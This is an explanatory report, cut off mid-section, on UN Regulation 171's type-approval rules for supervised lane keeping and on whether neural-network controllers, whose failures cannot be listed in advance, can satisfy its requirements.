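# Driver supervision rules and type approval for lane keeping by learned controllers

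## What is type approval, and what kind of lane keeping must a driver supervise?

Type approval is a national authority's certificate that a vehicle model meets a set of technical regulations, and a manufacturer needs it before selling the model. The regulations cover brakes, lamps, seat belts and much else. Since September 2024, one of them, UN Regulation No. 171, has covered systems that steer and control the car's speed while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. The regulation's term for such a system is "driver control assistance system", or DCAS. Its most basic function is to keep the car in its lane, and in some cars now on sale a neural network does the steering.

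### One approval, many countries

The arrangement rests on the 1958 Agreement, a treaty made in Geneva on 20 March 1958. Its full title, given in the United Nations (2024) notice of Regulation 171's entry into force, refers to conditions for "reciprocal recognition of approvals". A country that applies a UN regulation accepts the approvals that other countries have granted under it, so a manufacturer has to obtain approval only once. Sixty-one parties to the treaty applied Regulation 171 when they voted on a supplement to it, according to *UN R171* (2025), a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs.

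The rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). One of its working parties, GRVA, drafts the texts on automated and assisted driving, and WP.29 votes on them. According to a proposal published by the Council of the EU, regulations under the 1958 Agreement need only a qualified majority. The new text takes effect after a waiting period, unless a blocking minority of countries objects within six months (European Commission, 2025).

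UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets out the approval process. The manufacturer, or its representative, applies to the approval authority of a country in the treaty. It submits a documentation package describing the system's basic design and its links to the rest of the vehicle, and provides a sample vehicle to the authority or to a technical service, a test organisation that the authority has designated. The authority checks that the manufacturer has arrangements to keep later production in line with the sample. If the vehicle meets the requirements, the authority must grant the approval, so any discretion it has is in judging whether they are met. It then informs the other countries in the treaty. Every car of that type carries a mark with the letter E and a country number (4 for the Netherlands) inside a circle, followed by the regulation and approval numbers.

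The authority approves a type, meaning a group of vehicles that do not differ in essentials such as the design of the DCAS. One sample and one set of documents represent every car built to that design.

In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no authority approves the model before sale. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, points out in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that after sale, manufacturers must report crashes involving assisted driving to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates and can order recalls. ETSC thinks the American system is better at this stage because no central EU agency monitors such crashes.

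Tesla's supervised driving system has been released under both regimes. In the United States, Tesla has let drivers take their hands off the wheel at any speed since 2024, when it switched to monitoring them with a cabin camera. In the Netherlands, a 2026 update made driver monitoring stricter. The Dutch approval authority, the RDW, tested the update on its own track and on public roads before approving it for release to customers' cars, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*.

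### Three regulations that all concern lane keeping

Engineers classify driving automation using the SAE J3016 standard, which has levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the car helps with steering or speed. At level 2, it helps with both, and the driver supervises everything. From level 3 upwards, the car performs the whole driving task within stated conditions. At level 3, a person must still be ready to take over on request. At level 4, the car can bring itself to safety without anyone taking over, and level 5 has no restriction on conditions. UNECE places DCAS at level 2 and reserves the term automated driving system (ADS) for levels 3 to 5, because only systems at those levels can, by definition, manage every situation reasonably expected within their conditions. Legally, therefore, only an ADS may let the driver stop attending to the road.

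UN Regulation No. 79 is the oldest of the three. It governs steering equipment, including what it calls automatically commanded steering functions, which cover ordinary lane centring. It sets separate requirements for each function, and the driver must supervise throughout. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a 2018 revision, the 03 series of amendments, added driver-initiated lane changes, but only on motorway-type roads.

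Regulation 171 covers the same kind of supervised driving on more roads and with more manoeuvres. A steering function approved under Regulation 79 stays outside Regulation 171, even if the car is controlling its speed at the same time, unless the manufacturer declares it part of a driver control assistance system (DCAS). Two cars that feel similar to drive can therefore have passed quite different assessments.

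UN Regulation No. 157 has a misleading name. It covers the "Automated Lane Keeping System", where "automated" means level 3, so the driver need not supervise the system while it is active but must respond to a takeover request. GlobalAutoRegs lists an early draft limited to speeds below 60 km/h, roughly the speed of a motorway traffic jam, and a later version raised the limit to 130 km/h. (A broader regulation on automated driving systems, No. 185, follows in January 2027.) A car that keeps its lane on a motorway may therefore need constant supervision or may leave the driver free to look away, and nobody could tell which from outside.

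Specialists also make this mistake. *New DCAS regulation adopted by UNECE* (2025), published by the European information site Connected Automated Driving, classed DCAS as "Automated Driving Systems corresponding to SAE Level 2", a category that the regulation's own definitions rule out.

### Why Regulation 171 exists, and its versions

By the early 2020s manufacturers had systems that did more than Regulation 79 allowed. That regulation set separate requirements for each use, so every new capability required an amendment. UNECE says Regulation 171 fills this gap with general, "technologically neutral" provisions that can apply to many kinds of assistance. ERTICO, a European partnership on transport technology, repeated UNECE's example that lane-changing systems would no longer be confined to motorways.

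Regulation 171 has general provisions that cover functions nobody has designed yet, so it cannot spell out a test for each one, as a rule that details a single function can. Instead, it combines an audit of the manufacturer's documents, physical tests on a track and on public roads, and monitoring by the manufacturer once the cars are in use. According to UNECE's introduction to the text, this combination is meant to "compensate uncertainties" about situations that nobody assesses directly. The introduction gives no data on how well it does so.

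The regulation has changed quickly. Each numbered series of amendments is a new version, and older versions can remain in use for a time.

- **Original version (00), in force 22 September 2024.** WP.29 adopted it in March 2024. By ERTICO's summary, drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. The text reserved a paragraph for manoeuvres that the car starts by itself, and left it empty.
- **01 series, in force 26 September 2025.** This version brought in manoeuvres started by the car, on motorways. It also has a new introductory paragraph, in UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), the official Spanish text, conceding that the rules rest on data from a limited number of vehicles and placing them under continuous review.
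- **02 series, adopted in June 2026 and expected in force on 28 January 2027.** The treaty's administrative committee voted it through, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) confirms. The January date is the one that a UN status report of 17 November 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gives for most of the amendments then awaiting entry into force. The new series allows the car to start manoeuvres on all types of road if the driver's hands are on the wheel, and on motorways with hands off.

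GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists a late change to the 02 series that also lets countries stop accepting certain approvals from 1 September 2029.

Some governments were uneasy about having three versions in under two and a half years. According to the minutes of GRVA's January 2026 session, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the Chinese delegate asked whether any evidence showed that the earlier series were safe enough, and whether anyone had carried out evaluations or surveys before amending them. Norway's delegate raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies in the previous one. That explains the pace but doesn't answer the question about evidence. The chair of GRVA said only that the working party would welcome safety data from all delegations.

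Norway's second reservation was that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car may bring DCAS too close to an ADS. A small change in wording also suggests a move in that direction. Under the original definition of "dynamic control", only a driver is in charge of it and responsible for it. The 01 series removed that statement from the definition, although its introduction still leaves responsibility with the driver. The driver's legal duty has not changed since 2024, even though the car does more of the driving with each version.

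Hands-off systems are already on sale under these rules. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that BMW was the first manufacturer in Germany to get approval for a hands-off system in a car, the iX3, under Regulation 171. The car keeps its lane and changes lanes while tracking the driver's eyes.

### What the steering has to achieve

Paragraph 5.3.7.1 of the regulation sets the requirements for lane keeping. An active system must help keep the vehicle in a stable position in its lane. Within its boundary conditions, it must "at any time" ensure that the vehicle does not unintentionally cross a lane marking. This requirement applies up to a lateral acceleration that the manufacturer specifies. In the original version of the regulation, that value may not exceed 3 m/s² for cars and vans or 2.5 m/s² for buses and heavier lorries.

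Lateral acceleration is the sideways push that passengers feel in a bend. It equals the square of the speed divided by the radius of the curve:

a = v² / r

At 100 km/h, 3 m/s² corresponds to a curve with a radius of about 260 metres, and at 130 km/h to one of about 435 metres. The car has to slow down for tighter bends, and the regulation requires that the system can do this. The manufacturer must document how the system chooses its speed, and the authority assesses that strategy.

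A second limit rules out sudden, sharp steering. Lateral jerk, the rate at which sideways acceleration changes, must not average more than 5 m/s³ over any half second, so sideways acceleration can change by at most 2.5 m/s² in that time.

Even gentle steering within the numerical limits can quickly take a car out of its lane, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a straight lane 3.5 metres wide, with 85 centimetres to spare on either side. The system starts steering towards the next lane for no good reason, increasing sideways acceleration at 5 m/s³ until it reaches 3 m/s², then holding it there. The side of the car reaches the marking after about one second. Crossing it would breach the lane-marking requirement, even though the steering stayed within both limits.

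The text allows for the fact that the system might not reach the specified acceleration in bad weather, with different tyres or on a road that slopes sideways, but the system must not simply switch off in those conditions. If it reaches its boundary conditions and a front tyre starts to drift over a marking with no steering input from the driver, the system must avoid a sudden loss of support, keep assisting as far as it can, and warn the driver with a light and either a sound or a vibration.

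How strict the lane-marking rule is depends largely on the words "within the boundary conditions". UNECE uses a plain "shall" for requirements that it expects a system to meet always, including in every relevant test, and softer phrases such as "shall aim to" for those that circumstances may prevent it from meeting. The lane-marking rule uses the plain "shall", but it applies only within limits that the manufacturer sets, so an authority can judge compliance only if those limits are set correctly.

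### Controllers that learn

A learned controller is driving software whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data. In older systems, engineers wrote rules for finding the lane markings in the camera image, computing the car's distance from the lane centre, and turning the wheel in proportion to that distance. In a learned controller, a neural network performs some or all of these steps. Its makers train it on large numbers of driving examples and do not write rules for situations such as markings that fork at roadworks.

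The best-known example on sale in Europe is Tesla Assisted Driving, until recently called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla describes it as a system of neural networks that turn camera images into driving actions. It is a level 2 system, and the driver is responsible. The RDW approved it provisionally in 2026 under an EU procedure for new technology that existing rules do not allow. Ten other countries have recognised that approval, including Finland, which allowed immediate use on its roads (Vimal, *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*, 2026). EU member states may vote on Union-wide approval on 15 December 2026 (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026).

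The regulation's drafters have begun to take account of such software, which they seem to call a "non-rule-based algorithm". GlobalAutoRegs lists that phrase among the clarifications in a draft supplement to the 01 series, in connection with repeatability. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that GRVA sent the supplement forward in May 2026 for a vote in November.

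An approval authority faces a difficulty because it has always relied on the manufacturer's account of how a system fails, and Regulation 171 continues the practice. The manufacturer describes the system's boundaries and which of them the system can detect. For any it cannot detect, the manufacturer must justify to the authority why this does not affect safety. The system must detect and respond to failures such as a blocked or misaligned sensor, and the manufacturer must ensure that the driver can cope with the consequences. If people wrote the system's rules, engineers can go through the design part by part, work out what happens when each part breaks or meets a condition it was not built for, and record the results in a failure list.

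The same exercise still works for the cameras, wiring and steering motor of a car with a learned controller, but not for the trained network, which has no written rules to work through. The network can steer over a lane marking while every component is working and the car is inside every boundary the manufacturer has declared. The authority has a rule that the system must follow at all times within those boundaries, but no list of the situations in which it will break that rule.

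## Why can the failures of a learned controller not be listed in advance?

Engineers usually list failures using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). For each way a component can fail, they record a cause, an effect on the vehicle and a countermeasure. The method suits a conventional lane keeper because every component has a defined job, so engineers can tell what counts as a failure.

### Three rows for a conventional lane keeper

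Take the older, rule-based kind of system, reduced to two parts. A lane-marking detector reports the car's distance *e* from the lane centre and the angle *ψ* between the car and the lane. A steering law then calculates the steering angle *δ*:

δ = −k₁e − k₂ψ

Engineers choose the constants k₁ and k₂. If the car is too far left, the formula steers it right, and the correction shrinks as the car nears the centre.

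In this design, an engineer can work out what an error will do. Suppose that, on a straight road, the detector always places the car half a metre further left than it is. The steering law corrects until the reported distance is zero, so the car settles half a metre to the right of centre. With 85 centimetres to spare on either side, as in the earlier example, it stays in its lane. An error of more than 85 centimetres would put it over the marking. The detector therefore has its own specification, which engineers can test without driving the car.

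Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) carried out a full-scale analysis of this kind for the American regulator, NHTSA, in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*. They split a generic system into 24 functions and applied a similar set of deviations to each: the function does not happen, happens too much or too little, happens intermittently, or works in the wrong direction. They derived five safety goals for the vehicle and 47 functional safety requirements.

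The rows below combine failure modes, causes and effects from the appendices that NHTSA published with the study. The appendix tables have no column for countermeasures, so the last column here gives typical engineering measures.

| Component | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-marking detector | Keeps reporting old marking positions as the car moves | Broken connection inside the sensor | Too little or too much steering; car leaves the lane | Time-stamp each reading; warn the driver when readings go stale |
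| Lane-marking detector | Reports markings that do not exist | Fault in the sensor's output algorithm | Too much steering; car leaves the lane | Reject lanes of implausible width |
| Steering law | Steers in the wrong direction | Fault in the steering algorithm | Too much steering; car leaves the lane | Run a second calculation and switch off if the two disagree |

NHTSA lists twenty possible causes of a wrong steering calculation, including corrosion, a bad power connector, overheating and a fault in the algorithm. A reviewer can check the algorithm in a conventional design by reading its formula, but in a learned controller nearly all the failures of interest fall under that one entry.

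### From camera image to planned path

A controller trained end to end replaces the detector and the steering law with one neural network that maps images to a path, and training adjusts the whole network at once.

Training starts with recordings of driving, which pair camera images with the path the car then took. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tesla gathers them. After training on an initial set, the network runs in customers' cars without controlling them. More than 200 automatic triggers pick out moments when its predictions look wrong. Tesla collects those moments, labels them automatically, retrains the network, tests it and sends it out again. Searching traffic for failures in this way is sensible because they cannot be derived from the design.

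In imitation learning, the network's output for each recorded image is compared with what the driver did. Call the image xᵢ, the driver's path yᵢ, and the network's path f(xᵢ; θ), where θ stands for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Training looks for weights that make the average error over N examples small:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ‖²

The formula has no term for lanes or markings. A network trained this way keeps its lane only because the recorded drivers did. The error is an average, so a scene that occurs once in ten million examples has almost no influence on the result, however dangerous a mistake there would be. The recordings also contain few examples of recovering from the edge of the lane, because good drivers rarely drift towards it.

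Developers can add reinforcement learning to deal with this. They let the network drive in a simulator, award points for progress, deduct them for collisions or leaving the lane, and adjust the weights to raise the expected score. The training can now include lane markings explicitly, but the penalty applies only in situations that the simulator produces.

The network typically outputs a row of points that the car should pass through over the next few seconds. Conventional software turns those points into steering and speed commands.

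### Why the rows stay empty

In a row for this network, an engineer could enter "network" as the component, "plans a path across a lane marking" as the failure mode, and the car leaving its lane as the effect. The cause is harder to identify, and without it the engineer cannot choose a specific countermeasure.

Inside the network, large sets of numbers pass from layer to layer, and none of them has to be the distance *e*, so the 85-centimetre limit has nothing to apply to. Some designs add outputs that people can read, such as boxes around detected vehicles, but these don't reliably show whether the planned path is safe. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven learned driving models in a simulator. One of them, TransFuser++, correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive on at full speed. It also misjudged which way some badly parked cars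 were facing, yet sometimes steered around them safely.

Checking the network in pieces before assembly does not help much either. Developers often take a network already trained for general purposes and train it further for driving. Ullrich and colleagues point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2024) that this further training changes the weights and so makes earlier checks obsolete. They do not expect formal proofs of safety for systems this complex at present.

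No one can test a learned controller on every possible input. For a modest camera image of 1,280 by 960 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, the number of possible images has almost nine million digits. Most of those images are meaningless noise, but there are still too many realistic scenes to test. If twenty features of a road scene, such as the light, the wear on the paint and the bend, could each take ten values, there would be 10²⁰ combinations. Running them all at a thousand tests a second would take more than three billion years.

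Engineers of conventional systems also face large numbers of possible inputs, so they test a few and rely on the system behaving smoothly between them. The steering law above allows this because doubling the distance from the centre doubles the correction. Engineers cannot rely on such smoothness in a neural network. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) explains that the strong nonlinearity that lets a network represent almost any relationship also means that slight changes in the input can change the output a great deal. A network that passes tests on two similar roads may therefore still fail on a road whose features fall between theirs.

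### Known and unknown scenarios

A learned controller can leave its lane with nothing broken. Most of the failures in question are of this kind, called functional insufficiencies, and are covered by ISO 21448, the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 26262, for faults, which are abnormal conditions in hardware or software, such as a broken wire. The NHTSA study followed ISO 26262.

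ISO 21448 pairs each insufficiency with a triggering condition, the circumstance that turns a limitation into dangerous behaviour. A lane-marking detector may, for instance, be unable to tell a half-removed old line from a new one. The limitation does no harm until the car reaches roadworks where both lines are visible. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous:

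| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Confirm by testing | Improve the system or restrict its use |
| **Unknown** | No action possible or needed | Search for these scenarios, then treat them as known |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard therefore assumes that no list of hazardous scenarios will ever be complete, for any kind of software. NHTSA has also published a study of this type on lane keeping in a level 3 system, Becker, Brewer and Yount's *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (2020).

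Many failures of ordinary lane keepers fall in the known, hazardous area. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, found that the dominant single factors were faded markings, low contrast between paint and road, and sharp curves. *OpenLKA* (2025), which describes an open collection of lane keeping data, sorts the difficult cases by whether the root cause lies in perception, planning or control. Wang and colleagues also found that the cars often drifted towards the outside of a bend, by an amount that grew linearly with its curvature, so an engineer can predict the drift in a bend that nobody has driven.

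A learned controller's failures start out mostly in the unknown, hazardous area. Testing can move them into the known area one at a time, but nobody knows what range of conditions would cause each failure. If the car fails at one set of roadworks, the cause could be the cones, the sign, the shadows or some combination of them.

### What closed-loop tests have found

Gerstenecker and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate such causes. They built 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 metres, in the driving simulator CARLA. The first route in each pair is a standard CARLA situation. The second keeps the same road layout and traffic but changes one thing, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The changed routes cover 17 new types of scene. The tests were closed-loop, meaning the model's steering determined what it encountered next, so small errors could build up as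 they do on a road.

All seven learned models did worse on the changed routes than on the familiar ones, with success rates falling by an average of 22.8 percent. TransFuser++, which combines cameras with laser ranging (lidar), had the highest success rate on changed routes, at 61.1 percent, down from 78.5 percent on familiar ones.

The roadworks results show why a failure list would have been hard to write. The researchers scored each model out of 100 by combining its success rate with a driving score. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero when they removed the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to zero when they removed the cones and left the sign. It receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so poor vision can't explain its failure. The two models had come to depend on different objects, and an engineer would have struggled to work out which ones from either design.

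Among the four models that drove reliably on familiar routes, scores fell by 7.2 percent on average when the car only had to slow or stop for something unfamiliar. They fell by about 34 percent when it had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, a result that should concern a regulator of lane keeping. They fell by 53.6 percent when the car needed an unusual behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

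These percentages do not apply to cars on sale. CARLA's graphics are only partly realistic, research models train on far less varied data than a carmaker's fleet can supply, and some of the scenes are extreme, such as a wall with a full-size photograph of a road on it. A rule-based driver's success rate fell only from 97.0 to 95.3 percent in the same tests, but it had exact information about its surroundings and the researchers had extended it to handle these scenes. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether written rules handle surprises better. The finding most likely to hold outside the simulator is that a model can drive well for a reason its developers did not intend, and that this stays hidden until the reason no longer applies.

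Later work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports tests of a run-time aid for learned driving models, again on familiar and changed routes. One model, BridgeDrive, succeeded on 75.0 percent of the changed routes by itself and on 85.3 percent with the aid. Results also improved in scenes that required steering around something visually unfamiliar, but they remained the worst of the four groups.

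### The case that AI changes less than people think

Nolte and colleagues, who include engineers from Mercedes-Benz, MAN and Infineon, think AI is blamed for general difficulties of automated driving that come mostly from the open world. No developer can foresee every situation a car will meet, whatever software it runs. They accept that black-box networks, sensitivity to small input changes and the quality of training data are real problems specific to AI.

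They therefore propose starting the hazard analysis from behaviour. In their example, a car passes a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to stop in time. Analysts can identify this behaviour and set the goal of preventing the collision before asking whether the cause would be an electrical failure, a limited sensor, a poorly trained network or a gap in the specification. They then work back to requirements for the AI, for instance that the training data must contain labelled areas hidden from view. This is a position paper with a hypothetical example, and it contains no measurements of how well the approach works. It covers fully automated driving, but the reasoning applies equally to a supervised car.

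Evidence from ordinary cars suggests that unlisted and unannounced failures are not new. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 11 hours of real driving in 13 production models from three manufacturers, and describes none of the models as trained end to end. It tested whether the dashboard's lane display shows when the system can't see the markings properly. Yang, Ding and colleagues had no direct access to what each system perceived, so they estimated the true state statistically from the display, a separate vision system viewing the same road, and the driver's steering. By that estimate, the display reported only 47 percent of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive. In half of the episodes where the separate system had low confidence, the display never changed.

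The behaviour-based view is right that an authority has never had a complete list of failures, but it offers less guidance on what to do once one is found. With a rule-based system, an engineer can usually find the rule responsible and work out where else it will cause trouble, as with the drift in bends. With a learned controller, the engineer knows only that it fails in one scene and has to guess which similar scenes will also cause failures. An approval authority that finds one failure in a learned controller therefore learns much less about the others.

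### What can still go on the list

The conventional failure list still covers the cameras, wiring, power supply and steering motor, and the software that follows the planned path also has a clear specification. Engineers know that a fault in the computer's memory can corrupt one of the network's weights, and how to detect and correct such faults, but they can't trace how a corrupted weight would affect the steering.

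For the network itself, the practical alternative is to group failures by effect. The NHTSA study already organises its tables this way, under five headings: too little steering, which lets the car leave the lane; too much steering, which has the same result; unexpected loss of the system; a bad handover between system and driver; and interference with the car's other systems. A learned controller's failures fit these headings because its output is simple, although its inputs are complex. A planned path can be too far left or right, come too late, jump about or fail to appear, and there are few other possibilities.

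Analysts can also rate an effect without knowing its cause. Under ISO 26262, they grade hazards from A to D, with D the most serious, according to how often the situation arises, how severe the injuries could be and how likely someone is to prevent them. NHTSA gave a D to the hazard of a car actively steering out of its lane at high speed on a divided highway while the driver is not engaged.

A list of effects does not show how often each one will occur or on which roads, which an authority would want to know. Countermeasures based on such a list also have to work whatever the cause. One option is to limit steering, but the car in the earlier example reached the lane marking in about a second without exceeding either of the regulation's limits. Another is an independent monitor of the planned path. In a supervised car, every row of the list includes the driver as a countermeasure.

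## Does the text of UN Regulation 171 admit a controller without a complete failure list?

The wording of Regulation 171 determines whether an approval authority may accept a failure list with gaps in it. Most of the relevant wording is in Annex 3, which governs the audit of the manufacturer's documents. On the most natural reading, the manufacturer does not have to list every failure. It does have to declare limits within which the car never crosses a lane marking unintentionally, and with a learned controller that could prove the harder task. (Paragraph numbers here are those of the original version.)

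### Wording that favours a learned controller

UNECE defines a DCAS as any hardware and software "collectively capable" of assisting with steering and speed on a sustained basis. The definition does not depend on how the software was developed, which fits the technological neutrality promised in the introduction. An authority must grant approval once a vehicle meets the requirements, so it could not refuse approval merely because a neural network does the steering.

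Neutrality also means that a neural network must meet the same requirements as any other controller. The drafters seem to have had a different kind of system in mind, since the regulation defines a control system as one built from "discrete functional components" such as sensors and control units.

The differences in how the regulation words its requirements matter more in practice. Requirements use a plain "shall", the softer "shall aim to", or "shall be designed to". The drafters used the last of these for requirements that tests alone cannot verify, so the authority has to examine the design. Under Annex 3, a car that breaks a plain "shall" requirement during the assessment does not comply. If it misses a requirement with either of the softer wordings, the manufacturer can still explain why and show that the system remains free from unreasonable risk.

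Some requirements that a learned controller might well miss have the softer wording. The system "shall aim to" avoid or mitigate a collision when it detects the risk of one, and to detect its own boundaries. The lane-marking rule uses a plain "shall", so it does not allow such an explanation.

The phrase "shall be designed to" suits a learned controller less well than it might seem. The drafters expected an assessor to learn from the design what a test could not show, such as the strategy for slowing down in heavy rain. But a trained network's design consists mostly of weights, and an assessor would probably learn more from a test drive.

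The controllability requirement in paragraph 5.3.6.1 is an exception. Manufacturers must design the system so that its control actions remain controllable for the driver, allowing for the driver's reaction time. This applies to control actions "including, but not limited to" those that result from failures, so it covers a swerve that nobody predicted. The paragraph's suggested strategies include limiting the steering output, adjusting the car's position in the lane and monitoring the driver. Engineers can build all of these around a network without understanding how the network works. However, the paragraph doesn't specify a reaction time, and the car in the earlier example reached the lane marking in about a second.

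Manufacturers can also point to the introduction. Its paragraph 6 states that designers do not build these systems for "each and every situation" and that the driver is expected to be in control throughout. Under its paragraph 9, the driver's involvement compensates for what the system can't do, but that paragraph concerns traffic rules, which vary too much between countries for any system to follow them all. A manufacturer that cited it to excuse an unexplained lane departure would be reading it too broadly. In any case, approval depends on paragraphs 5 to 10 of the regulation itself, and the introduction can only help an authority interpret them.

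### The routine requirements

Many of the other provisions cause little difficulty because they concern the network's outputs, the parts around it or the company that makes it.

| Provision | What the manufacturer must do | Can a learned controller comply? |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3.7.1.2.1 | Keep average lateral jerk within 5 m/s³ | Yes; conventional software can limit the steering command |
| 5.4.1 | Make the system detect and respond to failures such as a blocked sensor | Yes, for sensors, wiring and computers |
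| 5.5.3.4.1.4 | Let the driver override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons | Yes; the override can act after the network |
| 9.1.8 | State whether steering assistance continues where only a kerb, road edge or row of parked cars marks the lane | Yes, from tests, without knowing which of these the network relies on |
| Annex 3, 3.2.2 | List the output variables and the range of control over each | Yes; there are few outputs |
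| Annex 3, 3.3.1 and 3.3.2 | List the system's units and outline what each does | Yes, if the network counts as one unit |
| Annex 3, 3.4.3 | Explain how the design keeps the car safe under fault conditions | Yes, for instance with a simpler back-up system |
| Annex 3, 3.4.4.2 | Describe the safeguards for when weather, dust or ice affects performance | Partly; engineers know the sensors' limits but can only sample the network's response |
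| Annex 3, 3.5 | Show that a safety management system is in place and in use | Yes; the audit concerns the organisation |

Annex 3 defines units as the smallest divisions of the system that it considers, and treats each as a single entity for analysis. This definition is useful to manufacturers because it does not require them to divide a neural network into smaller parts. The authority must check how the system reacts to a failure in at least one unit by feeding in false output signals. It could choose the network, substitute a path that leads over a lane marking, and observe how the rest of the car responds. This test would not require anyone to know what might make the network plan such a path.

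### Explaining the inputs and the logic

Paragraph 3.2.1 of Annex 3 is harder to satisfy. The manufacturer must list all input and sensed variables, define the working range of each, and describe how each affects the system's behaviour. An engineer could do this in a few lines for the rule-based lane keeper described earlier. The distance from the lane centre is one variable, and the constant k₁ gives its effect on the steering angle.

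For a learned controller, the answer depends on what counts as a variable. If each number in the camera image counts, even the modest image in the earlier example has about 3.7 million variables, and nobody could write the descriptions because the effect of each variable depends on all the others. If the whole image is one variable, the manufacturer can accurately write that the network plans a path from it, but this gives the authority almost no information.

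A more useful description would lie between those two. The manufacturer could vary measurable features of the scene, such as light, paint contrast and curvature, and report how the car's position in the lane changes with each. Annex 3 does not clearly require this. It calls for "a simple explanation" of the system's functions and for brief documentation, both of which favour the short answer. An authority that wanted more could argue that a sentence about planning a path from an image does not describe how the image affects behaviour. Even the fuller description would cover only the features that someone had thought to vary, just as researchers discovered PlanT 2.0's dependence on traffic cones by removing the cones.

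Paragraph 3.4.2 requires the manufacturer to explain the outline architecture of the software, identify the design methods and tools, and show evidence of "the means by which they determined the realisation of the system logic". The phrase fits software that programmers write from an engineer's specification. In a learned controller the logic comes from training, so the means are the recordings, the formula that training minimises, the simulator and its penalties, and the tests used to choose which version to release. A manufacturer can document all of these, so a learned controller can meet this requirement.

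How much the authority learns about a controller's training may vary by manufacturer, because neither the paragraph nor the corresponding entry in the annex's model assessment form mentions training data. One manufacturer might explain in full how it chose its recordings, while another might name its software tools and draw a diagram. Both could reasonably argue that they had complied.

### Boundaries that nobody knows about

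Regulation 171 relies heavily on system boundaries. The manufacturer must declare them and describe how the car behaves if the system stays active beyond them. Paragraph 5.3.5.4 requires the manufacturer to justify any declared boundary that the system cannot detect. This is sometimes easy. For example, a car that cannot measure how slippery the road is might still be safe if it always corners gently.

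Appendix 3 to the annex gives guidance on what to consider, covering the type, surface and geometry of the road, lane markings, roadworks, accidents, congestion, weather, light and other road users. These are conditions a car may meet rather than ways the system can fail, so a manufacturer can work through them for a learned controller as well as for any other.

But a network's weaknesses may not match these headings. For PlanT 2.0, "roadworks" would be too broad a boundary, and probably nobody would have thought of "roadworks without cones" in advance. The declaration form in Appendix 4 has a similar limitation. For a long-term construction zone, the manufacturer indicates whether the system will be unable to respond, will respond upon detection or will give an early warning, but the form has no column for a system that can usually handle one.

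Paragraph 5.3.5.4 applies only to declared boundaries. The definition of a boundary is wider and includes "conditions which impact the system's ability to operate as intended". A pattern of shadows that makes the network swerve fits that definition even if no one has discovered it, but the manufacturer has to justify it only once it has declared it. A company that searches hard for weaknesses therefore has more to justify than one that doesn't, and the authority has to judge the quality of the search as well as its results.

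A May 2026 proposal to amend these provisions, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require the system to leave active mode when it identifies that it has exceeded a boundary. The requirement would not apply during a driver unavailability response, the automatic safe stop for a driver who ignores all warnings. It also would not help when the system exceeds a boundary without identifying that it has done so.

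Undeclared weaknesses do matter under the lane-marking rule. Let B be the set of conditions inside the declared boundaries, and F the set of conditions in which the car would unintentionally cross a marking. Within the permitted lateral acceleration, paragraph 5.3.7.1.2 amounts to:

B ∩ F = ∅

B and F must not overlap. A manufacturer with a complete failure list could draw B to exclude F. Without one, it can only test a sample of conditions from B and report that none of them belonged to F. Making B smaller, for example by restricting the system to dry motorways in daylight, might still leave some of F inside. A boundary must be verifiable or measurable, so "scenes unlike the training data" would qualify only if the manufacturer could measure the difference.

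However, an authority that demanded proof of this condition could approve hardly anything, since the makers of conventional lane keepers also rely on samples. Appendix 4 suggests a more practical standard, under which a system counts as having a declared capability, including the ability to follow a lane, if it behaves as required in at least 90 percent of the corresponding tests. This standard is hard to reconcile with a rule that applies "at any time", and the drafters did not explain how the two fit together. An authority can at least refuse approval over a lane crossing in its own tests, and it can approve a car without proof that no crossing will ever happen.

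### Is there a duty to list failures?

The case for such a duty begins with paragraph 3.4.4 of Annex 3. The manufacturer must supply an analysis of how the system will behave in the event of "any individual hazard or fault" that bears on vehicle control or safety. The word "any" allows no exceptions, and a hazard need not involve a broken part. The authority must also confirm that the manufacturer has considered situations in which a fault-free system creates serious risks. The annex's example is "wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment", which fairly describes a network that misreads roadworks.

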